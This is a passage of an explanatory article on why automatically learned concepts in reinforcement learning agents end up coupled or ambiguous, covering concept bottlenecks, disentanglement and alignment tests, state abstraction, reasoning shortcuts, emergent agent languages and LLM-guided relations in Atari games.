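# Why automatically learned concepts in reinforcement learning have coupled or ambiguous meanings

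## What is a learned concept, and when is its meaning coupled or ambiguous?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent receives information about its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the standard set-up in these terms. When there are too many states to list, a neural network represents the policy or estimates the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows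 its policy.

When a policy is stored in a network, nobody can read it directly. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a navigation agent that sends a driver along an odd route. The route may avoid a traffic jam, but a driver who isn't told why has little reason to trust it. Researchers address this problem with two kinds of methods, which Saulières calls intrinsic and post-hoc. Intrinsic methods use a policy that a person can follow, such as a list of rules or a decision tree. Post-hoc methods explain an agent after it has been trained.

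Raw inputs make a poor vocabulary for explanations. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) imagine a photograph of a red sports car that a classifier has tagged "positive". A heat map can show which pixels mattered, but not whether the classifier responded to the car, to its being red or to its being sporty. This is why researchers are interested in concepts. A concept is an intermediate unit or variable of an agent that ought to stand for a high-level property of the situation, such as "the door is open". Researchers have not agreed on much beyond that. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists what should count as a concept in reinforcement learning among its open questions, and notes that most work assumes concepts are easy to perceive.

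### The concept bottleneck

The most direct way to give an agent concepts is to make every decision pass through them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for image classification with modern networks. Their model has two parts, a map g from the image to a short list of concept values and a map f from that list to the answer. For knee x-rays, g produces ten values, such as the narrowing of the joint space and the presence of bone spurs, and f turns the ten values into a grade of arthritis. In reinforcement learning the state replaces the image and the action replaces the grade:

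c = g(s), a = f(c)

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) defines each concept as a yes/no function of the state, such as "Paddle Location > 0?". These concepts reduce each state to a short list of answers, and the policy cannot distinguish states with the same answers.

Because f receives only c, a person can set a concept to a chosen value and observe how the output changes, which is called a concept intervention. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can switch that concept off and let f recompute the grade. If a network instead predicts concepts alongside its main answer, editing those predictions does not change the answer. Koh and colleagues point out that an intervention changes the model's value for the concept, not any actual bone spur.

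The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the knee x-rays, a bottleneck model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network; on photographs of 200 bird species, it misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the same concepts from the ordinary network, which had trained without concept labels. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a network's activations. On the birds, the probes got 9.3% of the concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Ordinary training had evidently not produced the birders' concepts, at least not in a form that a linear probe recovers well.

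### Where concepts come from

People choose and label the concepts in the x-ray model, and also in several reinforcement learning methods. The method in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) stores the correct concept values with each step of the agent's experience and trains on a sum of two losses, L = L_RL + λL_C, where L_RL is the ordinary reward-based loss, L_C measures errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets the weight of those errors. SCoBots, the agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), extend the bottleneck from image classification to sequential decisions. *CDE* (2025) reviews SCoBots and two other such systems and criticizes all three for needing someone to define the concepts beforehand, even though the right concepts may vary between environments.

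Other agents learn their concepts during training without labels. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) train teams of agents for cooperative games. Each agent compresses its own history h into a fixed number of concept slots, g(h), and computes the value of its actions from those slots, so that Q = f(g(h)). The designers choose the number of slots but not their contents. Sun and colleagues warn that unconstrained concepts "may drift into arbitrary latent codes", so they add a decoder that must rebuild the agent's observation from its concepts. The decoder forces the slots, taken together, to retain information about the observation, but it does not determine which slot holds which piece of information, or whether a slot holds one piece or a blend of several.

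Researchers can also extract concepts from an agent that was not designed to use them. They record the trained network's activations and break them into parts, for example by clustering, by principal component analysis, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each pattern of activations using a few active features out of many. The agent did not have to use these features to choose its actions, so, as Marconato and colleagues note, the features are not guaranteed to capture the same information as the network. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what drives the agent's choice, is separate from whether a person understands the features.

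Labelled concepts already have names, but a person or a language model has to name the others afterwards by examining the situations in which a unit is active and proposing a description. That description can fail because the unit responds to more than one thing, or because the situations fit more than one meaning.

### A key and a door

An agent in a gridworld, a game on a board of squares, might have to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk through it. The two yes/no factors that matter are whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open. (A factor is a property of the environment that can vary on its own.) Only the key opens the door, and the agent keeps the key after using it. The agent therefore always holds the key when the door is open, so only three of the four combinations occur.

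| Holds the key | Door is open | Occurs in play | Unit A: "holds the key and door shut" | Unit B, read as "door open" | Unit B, read as "holds the key and door open" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | yes | off | off | off |
| yes | no | yes | on | off | off |
| yes | yes | yes | off | on | on |
| no | yes | never | off | on | off |

A learned concept is coupled, or entangled, if its value depends on two or more factors that people treat as separate. For example, Unit A is on only when the agent holds the key and the door is shut. Its meaning is precise, but neither "key" nor "door" is an accurate name for it.

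A learned concept is ambiguous if two or more human descriptions fit it equally well across all the situations observed. For example, unit B is on when the door is open. "Door open" describes it without error, and so does "holds the key and door open", because the two differ only when the door is open and the agent doesn't hold the key (the bottom row), which never occurs.

Coupling concerns how a unit depends on the world, and ambiguity concerns how much the observations leave open, so the same unit can have both problems. If the network computes "holds the key and door open", then Unit B is also coupled, and ordinary play will never reveal it. Every unit in this little world has an alternative description that fits the observations equally well, because its value in the bottom row is unknown. Unit A agrees in all three observed rows with "exactly one of the two factors is true", and a unit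 for "holds the key" agrees with "holds the key or door open". Whether such an alternative makes a unit ambiguous depends on whether a person would seriously offer it as a description. For Unit B, "holds the key and door open" is a natural description because it picks out the state in which the agent should walk on.

Missing rows are common outside toy examples too. Raman and colleagues observe that k yes/no concepts allow up to 2^k combinations but that agents visit only a small subset of them, partly because the environment makes some combinations impossible and partly because the policy steers agents towards certain states. Concept accuracy, the usual check on a concept, does not detect the problem. It is the share of cases in which a unit matches its label, and for Unit B under the label "door open" it is 100% whichever of the two functions the network computes. Koh and colleagues note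 in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

### Disentanglement as a test by intervention

Marconato and colleagues use causal modelling to define "depends on" precisely. In their model, a set of factors G produces an observation X. The machine turns X into its units M, and a person looking at the same X turns it into her own concepts H. To see what the units depend on, one has to examine the map from factors to units, which goes from G through X to M.

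Correlations in recorded data are not enough to examine it, because factors can vary together for reasons that lie outside the machine. So the test uses interventions, in which an experimenter forces a factor to a value whatever the other factors are doing. A representation is disentangled if each unit depends on at most one factor: as long as that factor stays fixed, the unit does not move, even when the experimenter changes all the others. (This is an intervention on the world. A concept intervention, by contrast, overwrites the unit inside the agent.)

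Marconato and colleagues measure violations with a score that Suter and colleagues proposed in 2019. For a factor G, a unit M and the remaining factors R, it reads

score(G, M) = average over g of [ max over r of d( p(M | do(G = g)), p(M | do(G = g, R = r)) ) ]

Here do(G = g) means that the experimenter forces G to the value g, p is the resulting distribution of the unit, and d is a distance between two distributions, such as the difference of their means. The score is the largest shift in the unit that changing the other factors can cause while G is held fixed, averaged over the values of G. A score of zero means that the other factors do not shift the unit when G is fixed. The representation is disentangled exactly when every unit has some factor for which the score is zero.

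Suppose an experimenter edits the gridworld game directly, so that key and door vary independently and each is "yes" half of the time. With the key held at "yes", Unit A is on half of the time when the door varies freely, always on when the door is forced shut, and never on when it is forced open, so the largest shift is 1/2. With the key held at "no", the unit is always off and the shift is 0. The average of the two shifts is 1/4. Holding the door fixed instead also gives 1/4, by the same reasoning. Unit A is coupled because, on average, it still depends on each factor when the other is held fixed.

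Unit B's scores depend on what the network computes. If it computes "door open", the score for the door factor is 0, and if it computes "holds the key and door open", both scores are 1/4. The test resolves the ambiguity only because the experimenter can produce the bottom row by putting an agent without a key next to an open door. A log of ordinary play can't resolve it because the log doesn't include this case.

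A representation can pass this test and still spread a concept over many units. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) distinguishes entanglement, where one feature responds to several concepts, from feature splitting, where one concept is spread over several features. In that study's sparse autoencoders, most features were sensitive to a single concept, but a concept was often spread over many features. Splitting makes an explanation longer but doesn't necessarily make any individual unit misleading.

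### Alignment and the transfer of names

Even a disentangled unit can be uninterpretable, and Marconato and colleagues use a game to explain the missing property, alignment. A person has a set of knobs, one for each factor she can name, and a display of the machine's units. She turns the knobs one at a time and watches the display. When she can work out which unit goes with which knob, she writes the knob's name on the unit. The machine's units are aligned with her concepts if the names keep their meaning when she transfers them this way.

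The game fails for unit A because the door knob's effect on it depends on the key knob. With the key knob at "no", turning the door knob doesn't change the unit, so she may well conclude that the unit has nothing to do with the door. But with the key knob at "yes", every turn of the door knob flips it. Unit B is worrying because its problem can go unnoticed. If the knobs can only reach situations that occur in play, she will label it "door open" and never see evidence against that name.

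The formal definition says that each unit M_j must have the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where π(j) picks out one factor for the unit, μ_j is some function of that factor, and N_j is independent noise. Two conditions apply. The first is that M_j does not change while its own factor stays fixed, whatever the others do. Marconato and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second is that as the factor increases, the unit on average only rises or only falls.

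The second condition makes alignment stronger than disentanglement. Suppose a unit in the gridworld encodes the agent's distance from the door, and takes the values 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2 at distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 squares. The unit depends only on distance, so it passes the intervention test. Yet as the agent walks up to the door, the unit's value runs 2, 1, 4, 0, 3. An observer could memorise these five values but could not work out a new one from those already seen, and a larger board would have too many to memorise. A unit might also take the same value at several distances, and then even memorising the values would not let an observer tell those distances apart.

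The second condition is weak for yes/no factors, because a two-valued factor can only push a unit up or down, and the condition allows either direction. A unit that is off when the door is open and on when it is shut therefore counts as aligned, but a reader who assumes that "on" means "open" will get every case backwards. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example with made-up Latin concepts, in which "unum" matches the English "zero" and "nulla" matches "one". Several such assignments can fit the data and the model equally well, so choosing between them requires outside information. In this example, it comes from a probe that compares the two vocabularies and swaps the labels.

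A unit that matches one person's concepts may not match another's. The factors that generate an observation are also not the same as the concepts a person uses to describe it. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an apple that looks ripe. Few people could name the biological processes that make it look that way, but almost everyone understands redness, which causes nothing in the apple. They also note that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to the patient. Meaning can depend on context as well as expertise. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for teaching agents the meaning of relational words, starts from the observation that even "left" can mean different things in different environments.

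Whether a unit counts as coupled depends partly on the reader. Marconato and colleagues allow for this by grouping factors into blocks and letting the machine mix factors within a block, provided that a person can follow the mixing. For example, two units that give an object's position as an angle and a distance each blend its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Someone who thinks of position as one thing won't consider these units coupled, but would consider a unit coupled if it blended the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. Similarly, a player who already has a word for "ready to unlock" could treat Unit A as a single concept.

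Finding the right names for a machine's units takes far fewer labelled examples when the units are aligned with a person's concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider a person with ℓ yes/no concepts that can vary independently. If the machine's units encode these concepts without loss but are not aligned with them, matching units to concepts may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples. With alignment, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because varying each concept once is enough. For ten concepts, alignment reduces the number from up to about a thousand to about ten.

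The intervention test is clearest when the factors can change independently, but in most reinforcement learning environments they can't. For example, getting the key leads to opening the door. Marconato and colleagues extend the definition of alignment to linked factors, but concede that none of the metrics available to them suited that case, so it is still hard to check whether a realistic agent's concepts meet the definition.

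An ambiguity in Unit B may be harmless as long as the situation that would reveal it, an open door without a key, never occurs. Marconato and colleagues partly agree, saying that alignment need only hold approximately, and only for the concepts and values that appear in the explanations a person receives. But if another player leaves the door open before the agent has found the key, the two readings of Unit B give different values, and a reader who holds the wrong one will probably mispredict what the agent does next. Qing and colleagues list how well a person can predict the agent's actions among the standard ways of judging an explanation. Unit A can mislead even if the situations don't change. A reader who knows it as "holds the key" will see it switch off when the door opens and infer that the agent has dropped the key.

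What causes such units: the reward, the learning objective, the agent's own experience, the network, or the method of extraction? And what problems do they create for a person who has to rely on an explanation built from them?

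## Why does reward not fix what a concept means?

Reward affects an agent's concepts only through the actions they lead to. With a concept bottleneck, the agent's action is f(g(s)), where g(s) stands for the concept values. Let h be any reversible recoding of the concept values, such as one that swaps two units or replaces a unit with a blend of two. An agent could apply h to its concepts and then undo the change before choosing an action:

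f(g(s)) = f(h⁻¹(h(g(s))))

Suppose one agent has concepts g(s), another has concepts h(g(s)), and both take the same action in every state. They earn the same reward, even if a person could name every unit in g(s) and none in h(g(s)). An agent does lose reward if it gives the same concept values to two states that require different actions. Reward therefore constrains which states the agent must tell apart, but not how those distinctions are divided among the units.

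### Which states the agent must tell apart

The theory of state abstraction makes this constraint exact. A state abstraction is a function φ that sorts states into groups, and the agent treats all states in a group as the same. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent that must reach the exit at the far end of a wide hallway. The agent's position has two coordinates, but only its distance along the hallway affects the best action or the value of any action. So φ can ignore how far left or right the agent is, although a person would distinguish the two sides of the hallway.

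The map g in a concept bottleneck is a state abstraction. In an ordinary network, one can also interpret the internal features as a state abstraction and the remaining layers as an estimate of value, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier proposals into five types of abstraction. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) Their short companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restates the types and the main theorems. The table lists the types from the strictest, which merges the fewest states, to the loosest.

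| Abstraction | What merged states must have in common | Is the best policy for the merged states optimal in the real environment? | Does Q-learning on the merged states find an optimal policy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ_model | rewards and transitions one step ahead | yes | yes |
| φ_Qπ | action values under every policy | yes | yes |
| φ_Q* | optimal action values | yes | yes |
| φ_a* | an optimal action and its value | yes | yes, though the value estimates may never settle |
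| φ_π* | an optimal action | not always | not always |

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience. Two of the five types are especially relevant to concepts. Write Q*(s, a) for the return when the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An abstraction that preserves action values, φ_Q*, may merge states s₁ and s₂ only if

Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a

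An abstraction that preserves the optimal action, φ_π*, may merge them whenever the same action is best in both, whatever the values are.

Both φ_π* and φ_Q* allow an agent to merge states that people keep apart. In a corridor version of the key-and-door game, the agent starts at the left end, with the key in the middle and the door at the right end. The agent's best move there is a step to the right, whether or not it holds the key and whether or not the door is open, so φ_π* can merge all these situations. If each step slightly reduces the reward, φ_Q* has to separate them, because picking up the key and unlocking the door take extra steps. But if the key is sometimes red and sometimes blue, and either colour opens the door, holding a red key and holding a blue key have identical action values, so φ_Q* can merge them. φ_model, the strictest of the five, can merge them too, because the colour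 changes neither the rewards nor what happens next. An agent can therefore get the maximum reward without any concept of the key's colour.

What an agent needs to represent also depends on how it learns. Walsh and colleagues describe a small gridworld with four variables: the horizontal position X, the vertical position Y, a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal action values requires X, Y and the colour. Preserving the optimal action and its value requires X and Y, and preserving the optimal action alone requires only X. The colour matters for the action values because it determines the penalty for an action that changes the colour, which the agent never needs to take. An agent that learns action values may therefore represent colour just to estimate how bad that action is, and a person who finds a colour unit in the agent could wrongly conclude that colour guides its behaviour.

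Planning with X alone produces a suboptimal policy in this gridworld. States that share a best action can differ in value, and an algorithm that pools their values can misjudge the earlier choices that lead to them. Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search for a policy directly may still work with such an abstraction. A bottleneck before a policy can therefore discard more information than one before action values, such as the concept slots of Sun and colleagues.

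Exact ties in value are rare in large environments, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies abstractions that merge nearly identical situations and bounds how much return the agent can lose by merging them. A distinction that matters a great deal to a person may affect reward so little that the agent loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

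All these conditions limit which states an agent may merge, but they don't stop it from keeping more distinctions than it needs, or determine which unit represents which distinction. The theory is still in use. For example, *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recasts φ_model as a structure-preserving map between two systems. But the theory describes groups of states and doesn't specify how to encode them.

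### Twenty-four codes for the key and the door

A simplified version of the key-and-door game has three actions: fetch the key, unlock the door and walk through. Three states occur in play, and each needs a different action. The agent has two yes/no units, which can take four combinations of values, and it must assign a different combination to each state. Each such assignment is a code. The first state has four possible combinations, the second has three left and the third has two, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 codes.

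Both units must vary, because if one were constant, the other would have to separate three states with only two values. Each unit therefore has one value in one state and the other value in the remaining two. If the state it separates is the one without the key, the unit means "holds the key", perhaps with on and off reversed. If it is the state with the open door, the unit means "door open". If it is the third state, the unit is Unit A from the earlier table, "holds the key and door shut". A working code uses two of these three units. Each pair gives eight codes, because the units can come in either order and each can have its on and off values reversed.

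| The two units | Number of codes | Fetch the key when | Unlock the door when | Walk through when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "holds the key" and "door open" | 8 | key unit off | key unit on, door unit off | door unit on |
| "holds the key" and Unit A | 8 | key unit off | Unit A on | key unit on, Unit A off |
| "door open" and Unit A | 8 | both off | Unit A on | door unit on |

So 8 of the 24 codes match the two human factors up to order and sign, and the other 16 contain the mixture. All 24 get the same reward because f can map each of them to the right actions.

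A preference for simplicity does not favour the human factors here. In every row of the table, two actions depend on a single unit and one depends on both. Even an f that only computes weighted sums can handle every code, since three corners of a square never lie on one line. Unit A is coupled because it is useful for the task. It marks exactly the state in which the agent should unlock the door, so it predicts that action better than either human factor does.

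The share of codes that match the human factors shrinks quickly as factors are added. With three independent yes/no factors and a different best action in each of the eight states, there are 8! = 40,320 codes for three units, and only 48 of them, or one in 840, match the human factors up to order and sign. Reward doesn't determine which of these codes training produces, so something else has to. These counts don't give the odds that training will produce a code that mixes the factors, because training doesn't draw codes at random.

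More varied experience may not help either. Suppose another player sometimes opens the door before the agent has found the key. The agent should walk through, just as it would if it had the key, so it doesn't need to distinguish the two open-door states. Now 48 codes earn full reward: 24 that merge these two states and 24 that separate them. Still only 8 match both human factors, since a code that merges the two states can't include "holds the key".

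### Right actions from wrong concepts

A designer could try to fix the meanings by writing f by hand. For example, the agent could fetch the key if both units are off, unlock the door if only the key unit is on, and walk through whenever the door unit is on. On the three states that occur, these rules allow only two of the 24 codes. In one, both units mean what their names suggest, but in the other, the key unit switches off when the door opens, so it is Unit A labelled "holds the key". The agent behaves perfectly with either code. The designer could exclude the wrong code by requiring both units to be on before the agent walks through, but then an agent without a key would stand still in front of an open door.

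This failure is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model reaches the right output through concepts that don't have their intended meaning. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) gives the example of a driving system with the traffic laws written into it. The system might confuse pedestrians with red lights, because the car has to stop for both. The mistake does no harm as long as the system only has to decide when to stop. But if someone later adds a rule that an ambulance may pass a red light, and the "red light" unit responds to pedestrians, the ambulance will drive at them.

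Bortolotti and colleagues extend the idea to models that learn f as well as g, as concept bottlenecks usually do. In their main example, a model sees two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has to predict whether their sum is odd or even, but it receives no labels for the digits themselves. It could read each digit correctly and add them, or it could map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1 and get the same answers. With the digits restricted to 0 through 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts for a model with the correct rule built in and about 100,000 for a model that has to learn the rule too.

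They also prove when a model must learn the intended concepts. In the terms used here, the conditions are:

- The input determines the true concepts, so a sufficiently flexible g could always recover them.
- The true concepts determine the correct answer, with no randomness.
- The model fits the training data as well as possible.
- The model never gains by hedging: if two sets of concept values lead to different answers, dividing probability between them makes no answer more likely than the better of the two alone would.
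- Apart from versions of the intended solution, no pair of a fixed g and a fixed f gives the right answer for every combination of concepts in the training data.

Under these conditions, the learned concepts equal the true ones up to their order and a reversible relabelling of each concept's values, and f compensates for both changes. The last condition is the demanding one. The key-and-door game fails it, because 16 of the 24 codes contain the mixture. (Whether an agent can identify concepts from observations alone, without any task, is a separate problem.)

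The experiments used the same kind of images in two tasks, and how well the models learned the digits depended on the answers each task required. When the task was to predict the sum itself, a bottleneck model without concept labels had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 for the answers and 0.99 for the digits. A model that adds correctly can't take a shortcut on this task, because it must read each zero as 0 to get the sum of two zeros right, and pairing any other digit with a zero then fixes that digit's value. When the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd, the same kind of model scored 0.90 on the answers but 0.09 on the digits. A model with the correct rule built in scored 0.99 on the answers but only 0.43 on the digits.

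A model can also give correct answers while using a wrong rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck on pairs in which both digits were even, both were odd, or an odd digit came before an even one. A model can answer correctly on all three types by reducing each digit to 0 or 1 and subtracting the second from the first. That rule fails when an even digit comes before an odd one. Without extra supervision, the model scored 0.99 on familiar types of pair and 0.01 on this new type. Labels for every digit raised the score on the new type to 0.40, and adding direct training of f on the true digits raised it to 0.97.

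Bortolotti and colleagues tested three common remedies that need no labels: a reconstruction penalty, which works like the decoder of Sun and colleagues; entropy maximization, which spreads activity evenly across the concept values; and contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered copies of an image similar concepts. On the odd-or-even task, none of these improved the match between learned and true digits, even when combined. Contrastive learning did stop the model from lumping different digits together, but the model could still give those digits the wrong values. Labels for the digits improved every measure.

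These models are classifiers, which receive the right answer for every training input. A reinforcement learning agent receives only a score for what it tried, so there is little reason to expect reward to identify concepts when right answers don't. But another remedy on Bortolotti and colleagues' list, training on several tasks that share concepts, applies directly to agents. It can help because a wrong concept that works for one task may fail at another.

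### Symbols that two agents invented

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) shows this happening, and also shows what happens without enough constraints. Kottur, Moura and colleagues trained two agents, Q-bot and A-bot, to play a guessing game. A-bot sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, so there are 64 objects. Q-bot can't see the object, but only Q-bot knows which two attributes it has to report. In each of two rounds, Q-bot sends a symbol and A-bot sends one back. Q-bot then guesses the two values, and both agents receive a reward of 1 if the guess is right and −10 if it's wrong.

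The symbols have no meaning at the start of training. Q-bot can learn about the object only from the symbols in A-bot's two replies. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the other 20%, which combined familiar attribute values in new ways.

| Symbols available to Q-bot and A-bot | Does A-bot remember the previous round? | Both values right, training objects | Both values right, new objects | At least one value right, new objects |
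| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 and 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 and 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 and 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, A-bot mostly ignored Q-bot's messages and used its two replies as a serial number for the whole object. This worked perfectly on the training objects but failed on new ones, for which the bots had no agreed number.

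The agents didn't use one symbol per attribute value, even though Q-bot had as many symbols as there were attributes (three) and A-bot had as many as there were attribute values (twelve). Q-bot used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it needed, and A-bot then divided the sixteen possible answers among combinations of its two replies. These symbols were coupled in the sense used here, because A-bot's second symbol had no meaning apart from its first, and the same symbol stood for different attributes in different tasks.

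The bots' symbols matched single attributes only when Kottur and colleagues cut A-bot's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Q-bot then learned to use each of its three symbols to ask for one attribute, and A-bot replied with that attribute's value. Even then, the reply "1" meant blue after a question about colour and triangle after a question about shape, so a reader had to know the question to understand the answer.

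Counting explains why these restrictions worked. Suppose the task is to report colour and shape, and Q-bot's questions depend only on the task. A-bot's two replies have 4 × 4 = 16 possible combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of a colour and a shape. If the agents are always right, no combination is left to convey style, so neither reply can depend on it. Q-bot has only three questions, so it has to reuse one of them when the task is shape and style. By the same reasoning, the reply to that question can't depend on colour, so it must depend on shape alone. Reward leads to replies about single attributes here because the tasks overlap and there are no spare combinations of replies.

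The designers could impose these restrictions only because they knew the world had three attributes with four values each. The agents earned full reward on the training objects in all three settings, so reward alone did not favor the readable language. The experiment is nearly a decade old and used small networks in a tiny artificial world. Researchers have since studied richer settings. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), which still cites the result, studies languages that emerge when agents forage together.

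### "Left of" in three Atari games

*GRAIL* tests a more recent approach, in which a language model supplies part of the meaning and reward supplies the rest. Part of the agent's policy is a set of logic rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. Reward can train this network, because better truth values lead to better actions. In the guided version, GPT-4o or Claude first writes a short program for what the relation means in general, and the training loss includes a penalty for departing from it:

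L = L_RL + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_CA

Here L_RL is the reward-based loss, and L_CA measures the disagreement between the learned relation and the program over a 49 × 49 grid of offsets. The weight c sets how strong the guidance is, t is the current training step out of T, and γ determines how far the guidance fades by the end of training.

The relations were first trained in simplified games that had no enemies and gave rewards only for major achievements, such as reaching the top of the screen in Kangaroo. The table gives average scores over three training runs, with standard deviations.

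| Source of the relations' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward alone | 1280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 |
| GPT-4o's program, unchanged | 1112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 |
| Claude's program, unchanged | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 |
| Reward with guidance from GPT-4o | 3540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 |
| Reward with guidance from Claude | 3625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 |
| Definitions written by experts | 3683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 |

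In Kangaroo, guidance nearly tripled the score and brought it close to the score with expert definitions. Neither reward alone nor the language model's program alone did nearly as well. In Seaquest, guidance made no clear difference, since the agent trained on reward alone scored between the two guided agents. In Skiing, where scores are negative and higher is better, the agent guided by Claude scored −5021 and the one guided by GPT-4o scored −5253. The best agent without help from a language model scored −5086, so guidance gave at most a small advantage. Guidance seems to help most when reward alone leads the agent to a poor solution. Three runs per method are too few to say much about the smaller differences.

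An agent can score well even if a relation it uses has lost its ordinary meaning. In Skiing, the player moves downhill and has to steer before reaching a flag. With Claude's guidance, the agent learned a version of "left of the flag" that is most active when the player is left of the flag and still above it. Like Unit A, this relation is useful because it combines two factors. A person who takes the name literally would expect the relation to hold just as well when the player is level with the flag or below it.

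*GRAIL* reports a tension between reward and faithful meaning. During training on Kangaroo, the agent completed more goals as its relations moved further from the language model's programs, and letting the guidance fade sped up learning. But this didn't necessarily move the relations further from what people mean, because the programs were poor definitions. For instance, Claude's version of "left of the ladder" ignored which platform the player was on, and the agent's changes partly corrected that.

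Other changes were clearly errors. In some runs, "left of the ladder" was active for a ladder on a different platform. "On the ladder" favoured the top platform even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned so much reward. These agents still scored reasonably well. Such errors typically appeared when the guidance was too weak, but guidance that is too strong holds the agent to a generic definition that doesn't suit the game. The researchers judged the meanings by inspecting heat maps themselves, so the evidence doesn't show how often other people would misread the relations.

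In the full versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest, with enemies restored, the agent with the highest score was not the one that achieved the main goal most often. In Kangaroo, the agent with Claude's guidance had the highest score, 8155, but reached the goal only 0.79 times per episode, against 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions had the highest score, 4706, but never completed a rescue of the divers, while the agent with GPT-4o's guidance completed 1.05 per episode. Relations defined by experts therefore didn't guarantee that the agent would pursue the intended goal. All the relations stayed fixed during this stage. *GRAIL* had frozen the learned ones beforehand so that short-term rewards could not change their meaning.

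## Can an agent find human concepts without being told what they are?

Reward doesn't determine how an agent divides information among its units, so designers often add a training objective for the units themselves. This objective needs no human labels if it uses only what the agent observes and does. The simplest such objective is reconstruction. In an autoencoder, an encoder network g turns an observation x into the values of a few units, and a decoder network d rebuilds the observation from them. Training minimizes the error ‖x − d(g(x))‖². Because there are only a few units, they have to capture the main ways observations differ.

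An agent's learned concepts don't each have to capture a single difference between situations, because its policy can undo a reversible recoding of them without losing reward. Similarly, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) points out that an autoencoder's decoder can undo any reversible recoding of the units without changing the reconstruction error.

### Independent units can still be blends

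Designers can also require the units to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. This excludes some blends. Suppose a ball's height and the room's brightness vary independently. If one unit encodes the height and another encodes the height plus the brightness, the two units are correlated and violate the requirement.

Other blends pass. Let z₁ be the height and z₂ the brightness, and suppose that both follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

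u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The variables u and v both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. A decoder can recover the height as (u − v)/√2 and the brightness as (u + v)/√2, so u and v explain every observation as well as z₁ and z₂ do. But if someone brightens the room by one unit and leaves the ball alone, both u and v rise by about 0.71, because each mixes height and brightness.

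The same problem arises with yes/no factors in the edited key-and-door game, where the two factors vary independently. A unit for "holds the key" and a unit for "exactly one of the two factors is true" are also independent of each other. Each is on half of the time, and together they determine both factors.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that any two or more independent continuous factors have infinitely many reversible recodings that preserve their joint distribution but make every new unit depend on every factor almost everywhere. Gaussian factors are the easiest case. For other factors, one can stretch each until it is Gaussian, rotate them together, and reverse the stretch. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the original factors is entangled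 with respect to the recoded ones. Since both sets produce the same observations with the same probabilities, no amount of this data can determine which set a person would recognize.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and that nothing restricts how they produce the observations. It also assumes that the learner sees only separate observations, with no labels, time order or actions. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. They say that learning may succeed in practice if a method has suitable inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. Those preferences have to match how the data arise, and no one can confirm this from the observations alone.

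### Twelve thousand models

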